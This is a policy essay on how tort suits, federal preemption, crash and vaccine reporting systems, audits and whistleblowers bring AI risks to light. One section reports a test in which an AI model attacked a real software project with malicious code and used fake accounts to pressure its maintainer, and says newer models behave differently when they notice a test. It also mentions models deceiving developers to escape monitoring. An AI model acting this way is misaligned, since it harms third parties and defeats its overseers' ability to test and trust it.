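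Tesla had the data, but that does not prove that it hid the data. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the file, but did not find enough evidence that it had withheld the file on purpose. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. At the trial three months later, a Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its servers. In a different Florida wrongful-death suit, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over evidence, according to Electrek.

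The public might never have learned any of this if the case had settled. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted people to know what Tesla had done. Many families could not afford to refuse such an offer. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial and won two others.

Federal officials already knew about the general danger. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads they were not designed for. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The two experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) thought that fixing these weaknesses would do more to prevent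 future harm than fixing the missing data. The suit confirmed a known hazard in unusual detail. The newer lesson was that a carmaker could be wrong when it told investigators it had no crash data. Lawyers may not be able to check such a claim this way again, because the hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal (2026)). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. It had earlier argued that the dispute over the data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury, and that the verdict would "chill innovation" (Fortune (2025)). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, and the appeal was still pending in August. Even if Tesla wins, the evidence from the trial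 will stay public.

### What can stop a suit against a chatbot company

People who sue over chatbots face several defences that could end their cases before they see any company documents. Developers argue that chatbots are services. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove carelessness, while someone injured by a defective product often does not. Developers also argue, as Just Security points out, that they owe no duty of care to people who turn to a chatbot for therapy. If a judge accepted both arguments, neither a product claim nor a negligence claim would survive.

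In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway accepted neither at the dismissal stage. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would clearly be a defect in the app, and the plot of a romantic story would be an expression. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with a suicidal user is harder to classify, because it comes from how the company trained the model but appears only in the model's words. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) observe in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that judges are using terms such as "defect" and "design choices" that courts had recently applied to social media.

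Conway also let Garcia sue Google for supplying technology to Character.AI, which could have given Garcia access to Google's files as well. But the ruling was one trial judge's view at an early stage, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it. Law professor Eric Goldman warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

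Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write and its users' right to read it. In a motion quoted by the think tank AEI, the company claimed that courts had consistently dismissed suits over "allegedly harmful speech" of this kind. Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group that supports the defence, calls her analysis "cursory" on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. If higher courts accept the defence, developers will be able to raise it on a motion to dismiss, and it will block discovery as effectively as preemption would.

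Developers may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Conway's ruling did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). The law seems a poor fit for text that a company's own model writes, but a developer could argue that the model was responding to the user's words or repeating something from the web.

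Some disputes never reach a judge because of an app's terms of use. Another mother, testifying alongside Garcia, told senators that her case against Character.AI had gone to arbitration (Futurism's *Safety Last*), a private process that usually allows less discovery and leaves no public court file. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would stop companies from enforcing terms that restrict where users can bring claims. It would also let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law, and would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Congress could therefore make it easier, as well as harder, to get AI companies' documents.

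Even a successful suit may come too late to tell people much about the products they are using. The Benavides case went to trial six years after the crash. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after releasing it. A jury's verdict on the design of such a model may be mainly of historical interest. Evidence about how the company tests its models and responds to warnings should stay useful for longer, since those practices carry over from one model to the next.

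Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. A chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager, but not what the teenager would have done without it. The Raines and OpenAI have the same chat logs and disagree on this point. Garcia's case settled, which left the question open and added no evidence on it.

### Which AI risks can a lawsuit detect?

A lawsuit is unlikely unless someone knows they were harmed, suspects an AI system contributed, and can identify a company able to pay. Some AI risks meet these conditions much more often than others.

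| Risk | What a victim can usually see | What discovery could add |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent personal injury | The injury, and often the chat log or the crash | Internal tests, and complaints from other users |
| Discrimination | A rejection, but rarely the reason | Rejection rates for whole groups of people |
| Cyberattack through a model | The break-in, but rarely which model helped | The developer's record of the attacker's account |
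| Rare catastrophe | Nothing until it happens | Test results, if a smaller related harm leads to a suit first |

Lawsuits work best for frequent personal injuries, because the victims are easy to find and their cases can be compared. Discrimination is harder to detect, since a job applicant sees only their own rejection, but discovery can help a great deal once a suit begins. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, after employers using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that it discriminates by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday said that applicants received 1.1 billion rejections through its software during the period in question. Records on that scale could reveal patterns that New York City's few published audits can't. Mobley's suit relies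 mainly on federal discrimination law, though, so preempting state AI laws would not end it.

The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. The developer might know, because it can examine the attacker's account, but tort law doesn't generally require it to tell the victim. Many victims also lose only money, and courts in many states don't allow negligence claims between strangers for financial loss alone. Lawsuits are therefore unlikely to give early warning that criminals have found a new way to use a model.

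### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that the developer could have prevented with the same precautions that reduce the risk of catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk that the developer took.

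Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion. If such a release also leads on average to ten smaller, related injuries that reach court, each award would include an extra $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk, so it would save money by taking any precaution that cost less than the expected harm it prevented.

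This could also reveal information. To set the damages, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so the plaintiff's lawyers would ask for the developer's internal tests and experts would argue about them at trial. A suit over a minor injury might expose evidence of a major danger. But the estimate would be extremely uncertain, and the prospect of such large awards would strengthen the incentive Wagner described for companies to avoid learning about risks.

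Current law would rarely allow awards like these. Punitive damages normally require proof of malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. In the invented example, someone with a $1 million injury would receive punitive damages of 100 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court also barred juries from directly punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the punitive damages in the Benavides case cut to three times the compensation if the verdict stands. That would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. Judges or legislators would have to change the law for Weil's proposal to work.

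The more basic objection is that lawsuits come only after some harm has occurred. Weil's proposal depends on smaller, similar accidents happening before a disaster. This is plausible for careless failures, such as an agent that damages a company's computers while trying to finish a task. The proposal would not help with a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage, or one that gave a terrorist a working weapon on the first attempt.

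### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

One of the most revealing incidents of 2026 caused no known harm, so no one had grounds to sue. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

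The institute then replayed the scenario with changes to find out why the model had attacked. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often mentioned that they were in a test, which makes it hard to know how they would behave outside one. An expert witness with access to the model could run similar replays, but only after someone had suffered harm and sued, by which time the developer might have retired the model.

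The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, also without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned, without telling the police, the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that people often learn about the risks of online platforms from leaks, whistleblowers and outside testing, and he did not mention lawsuits.

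These sources are also limited, because a company can usually decide how much to disclose. Lawsuits may make companies less open. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are using its admissions about Hugging Face against it, and other developers may respond by publishing less about their own failures. This risk is a reason to make incident reports compulsory, or to limit their use in court as federal law does with reports about medical devices.

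Tort suits have mattered most so far where a company held the record of one person's injury. Without them, the public would probably not know that Tesla had the Benavides crash data, and Garcia's lawyers would not have read her son's last messages. OpenAI might also have taken longer to admit that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Government testing and disclosures by developers and victims, rather than lawsuits, have revealed that models attack real targets or escape their tests. Barring injury suits would not have hidden any of the 2026 incidents described here. But it would prevent plaintiffs from using discovery to check whether developers' accounts of such incidents are complete, which nobody has yet had the chance to do.

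## Could federal testing and reporting replace what preemption removes?

A court can order a company to hand over its files only after someone has suffered harm and sued. A federal agency can ask for the same information earlier and from every company, and can test a model before the public uses it. Supporters of preemption can therefore argue that the country would learn more about AI from one strong federal programme than from scattered state rules and lawsuits. Federal reporting systems for cars, aircraft and vaccines show how well such a programme can work and what it tends to miss.

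### The case for a single expert agency

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires scarce specialists and some secret information. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to attract such specialists far more easily than states can. They point to the thousands of scientists at the FDA and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. The nearest equivalent for AI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is tiny by comparison, with funding of $15 million a year according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual civil-service scale allows.

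A single agency can also make every developer report in the same format, so its staff can compare incidents across companies. A developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to one agency with secure facilities than to fifty state governments with different public-records laws.

Congress could require federal testing and reporting without overriding any state law. Preemption adds knowledge only if companies would otherwise block these requirements, or would tell the government less for fear that states and plaintiffs would use their answers against them. Both are plausible, and the existing systems offer some evidence on the second because they treat liability very differently.

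### Early warnings from carmakers

Congress passed the TREAD Act in October 2000, about two months after the Firestone recall. Since 2003 the larger vehicle manufacturers have had to send NHTSA quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of problems from their own staff and dealers). They must also list each claim that a defect killed or injured someone. NHTSA publishes the figures on deaths, injuries and property damage, but keeps most of the complaint, warranty and field-report data confidential because competitors could exploit it.

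The system has helped NHTSA open and widen investigations, but it failed in the Cobalt case. NHTSA received the state trooper's report blaming the ignition switch through the system in 2007. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that GM had filed the crash under a code meaning that none of the listed parts was involved, although the trooper's report named both the switch and the airbags. Manufacturers sort problems into about two dozen broad categories, and NHTSA had done little to check their choices. Honda omitted 1,729 claims of death or injury from its reports over eleven years and blamed data-entry and programming errors. It paid $70 million in penalties in 2015 for this and other reporting failures.

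The TREAD Act did not restrict injury suits. The early-warning system had been running for about ten years when the Meltons' expert compared the two switches. An outsider who thinks NHTSA has missed a defect can petition it to investigate, but a federal appeals court held in 1988 that judges can't review a refusal.

### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. They had one day to report a serious crash. The agency publishes the reports, but companies can black out details they consider confidential. Tesla has withheld its descriptions of each crash, while Waymo has made many of its own public.

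These reports let NHTSA connect crashes that no single plaintiff would have connected. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after four reports of crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. But a company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot inquiry in April 2024, it noted that Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data to the company only if an airbag or similar device had deployed, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes.

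NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report a serious crash and no longer requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was that the car needed towing. The longer deadline probably does little harm, since investigators rarely act within a day. Dropping the towing crashes does more harm, because nobody can later check whether they were becoming more common. Two months after the change, NHTSA began asking why some of Tesla's reports had arrived months late. Those late reports, and Cruise's false report about the pedestrian its car dragged, show how much the system depends on companies' honesty and care.

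### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The federal government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and it publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more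 than two million reports, many of them about near misses that nobody could have sued over.

In aviation, a person who reports a problem is shielded from the regulator's penalty, but injured passengers can still sue the airline or the manufacturer. That protection is much narrower than what an AI developer would want, though people who want to protect developers from liability could cite this record. Pilots also can't report what only a manufacturer knows. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that its employees had misled the FAA about the plane's flight-control software.

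An agency can also have the reports and still miss the danger. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then used voluntary reports and other FAA data to count 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come close near the airport, including 85 when they were very close.

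### Vaccines

Childhood vaccines are the best example for the view that good surveillance can replace lawsuits. Under a 1986 federal law, a family that blames a vaccine for an injury must first seek compensation from a federal fund. The manufacturer isn't a party to the claim, so the family learns little from its files. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the law bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left a "regulatory vacuum" because nobody would make manufacturers improve their designs.

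The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System is one of the government's two main ways of watching for vaccine injuries. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain problems to it, and anyone else may. The public can search the reports. In July 1999, less than a year after the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield went on sale, 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction led federal officials to recommend suspending its use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated the risk at about one in 10,000 infants.

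The second system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, uses the medical records of several large health systems to compare vaccinated people with others. Its researchers found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one more fever-related seizure for every 2,300 children than separate injections did. No family could have proved this in court, because many toddlers have such seizures anyway. Surveillance is better than litigation at detecting this kind of small increase in risk.

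The Datalink works because doctors and hospitals, not the vaccine's manufacturer, write the records. AI has no comparable independent records. Users can read their own conversations with a chatbot, but only the developer can search everyone's. Without independent access to those conversations, a system for monitoring AI harms would be more like the TREAD Act's, which relies on manufacturers' reports, than like the Datalink.

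A national system also depends heavily on the officials in charge. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccine use. Although the committee interprets safety data rather than collecting it, good data is of limited use if people misinterpret it.

### What the AI bills would collect

Under the federal AI bills, the government would collect some information that the states don't. State law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July FRONTIER Act, in the text from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would also cover the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, even if no one was harmed.

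The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident. It also dropped the requirement that an incident involve harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The July bill restored those cases on the same terms as the states' laws and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. It would also require large developers to summarise, every three months, the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Lawsuits are unlikely to reveal those risks early, because a model that customers have never used has few potential victims outside the company.

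The bill applies only above a threshold of computing power, which a new under secretary of commerce could raise but not lower. Developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power, so the threshold could exclude models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

The public would learn much less than the government. From 2028 the under secretary would send Congress and the president an annual report with anonymised, combined figures. Developers would not have to report how many people had used a model or for how long, so even officials might struggle to tell whether a rise in incidents reflected a higher rate of incidents or just more use.

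The FRONTIER Act also would not track everyday injuries. The death of one teenager after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, would not normally count as a critical safety incident. The bill leaves lawsuits over such cases in place, but if a later Congress barred them, the bill's reporting system would provide no information in their place.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

Outside auditors could catch some of what developers leave out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A summary of the bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defines "large" as revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation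 to judge whether the framework was good enough. The June draft had required every large developer to hire one.

Licensed organisations would have a stronger position than annual auditors. A developer could forbid its auditor to copy documents or even take notes, but could impose only narrow restrictions on a licensed organisation, which would have to report any important limits on its access. The organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften it first. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This would give it a good reason to put warnings in writing, whereas liability can give developers a reason not to. But the developer would still choose and pay the organisation.

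A weaker form of auditing may start sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin before those standards exist. In a letter published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition warned senators that voluntary commitments to openness "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

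Employees can correct a company's account without waiting for an auditor. The June draft would have barred retaliation against AI workers who reported violations of federal law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls this the draft's "best-thought-out provision" and notes that the July bill dropped it. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it gives employees who do so no new protection from dismissal. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, and those protections would probably survive, because retaliation isn't among the subjects the bill reserves for the federal government.

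Two proposed federal bills may close some of these gaps. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. On the same day, three other members of Congress published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. That bill would require incident reports and outside checks, and would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Until both texts are public, nobody can tell how much an auditor could see or who could read the results.

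### When the developer and the agency are both wrong

The Cobalt case is the hardest for a federal system because a family's lawsuit uncovered what both GM and NHTSA had missed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a researcher who suspected a similar mistake could send in a report, but the under secretary would not have to read it. The researcher also could not challenge redactions in a published assessment. Only federal officials and state attorneys general could request a review, and the under secretary would decide the outcome.

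State attorneys general come closest to being outsiders with real power. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules. Such a suit would normally involve discovery, which is a considerable strength of the bill. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. The federal government could therefore take over a case that might have exposed its own misjudgment of a developer.

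Under the June draft, states would also have received non-public reports. The White House accord gives outsiders no comparable right, but the SAFE AI outline would let states create one. For now, an injured person's lawsuit is the only one of these routes that doesn't need the cooperation of any official other than a judge.

The table compares the main designs, assuming that each works as intended.

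| Design | What the government learns | What outsiders can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal scheme | What companies volunteer or existing agencies can demand | Documents from lawsuits, if the wording spares them |
| Federal ceiling with compulsory reporting | Whatever the federal rules ask for | Published summaries |
| The same ceiling with a clear savings clause | The same | Company documents too, once someone is injured and sues |
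| The same ceiling with an expiry date | The same, until it ends | Published summaries at first; states can demand more later |
| Federal floor | The same, plus whatever states pass on | Anything that stricter states make public |
| Protection from suit in return for disclosure | Possibly the most, if companies are frank | Very little that a company leaves out |

A federal floor combined with a savings clause for tort suits preserves the most knowledge about AI risks, though it gives companies the least uniformity. If Congress insists on a ceiling, the savings clause matters more than the date preemption expires, because it lets people sue as soon as they are hurt.

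Protection in return for disclosure is the riskiest design, but the risk depends heavily on the details. Congress could keep an incident report out of evidence, as it has done with reports about medical devices, while letting plaintiffs prove the same facts from the company's other records. The developer could then report frankly without having the report used against it in court. The FRONTIER Act doesn't offer this protection, although it gives licensed auditors broad immunity. Giving developers full immunity from suit would be much harder to justify, because lawsuits are the best way to check whether a company has disclosed everything.

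### Preemption in steps

Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress should not try to settle the division of authority over AI all at once. Early power stations could supply only customers within a few miles, so cities regulated them first. States began taking over in 1907, and Congress claimed authority over interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after long-distance transmission had created a national market. Nobody in the 1880s could have predicted that division. Congress waited until 1978 to stop states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and still left them in charge of matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

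Bullock concludes that preemption should cover roughly what the federal rules replacing state law cover. A federal transparency requirement for frontier developers would justify overriding state transparency requirements for those developers, but not state laws on driverless cars. The FRONTIER Act mostly meets this standard, apart from its treatment of smaller developers. Bullock favors going slowly partly because, if states can't regulate, nobody can learn from experience which of their rules are useful and which are merely a burden.

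Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of technologies. Congress has rarely overridden state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and the major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act also has support from both parties, with three sponsors from each listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for Congress to preempt state laws is after conflicting ones have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched.

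Bullock accepts that this is a reasonable argument for acting early. Once companies have built their procedures around a state's rules, and officials and advocates have a stake in them, a poor rule can stay in force despite evidence against it. California's car-exhaust rules got their exception from federal preemption partly because they already existed, although the exception proved useful as a testing ground. Colorado retreated quickly from its AI Act, but no company had adapted to it yet. A federal ceiling can become just as entrenched, and its mistakes apply nationwide.

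An expiry date, like the three-year limit in the June draft, is the usual compromise. Bullock suggests that even three years may be too long for AI and that two might be better. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in early 2027 with a two-year limit, the Act's reporting schedule would give it at most two annual incident reports, both containing only anonymised totals, before it had to decide whether to renew the ceiling. Quarterly reports describing each incident would give it a much better basis for that decision.
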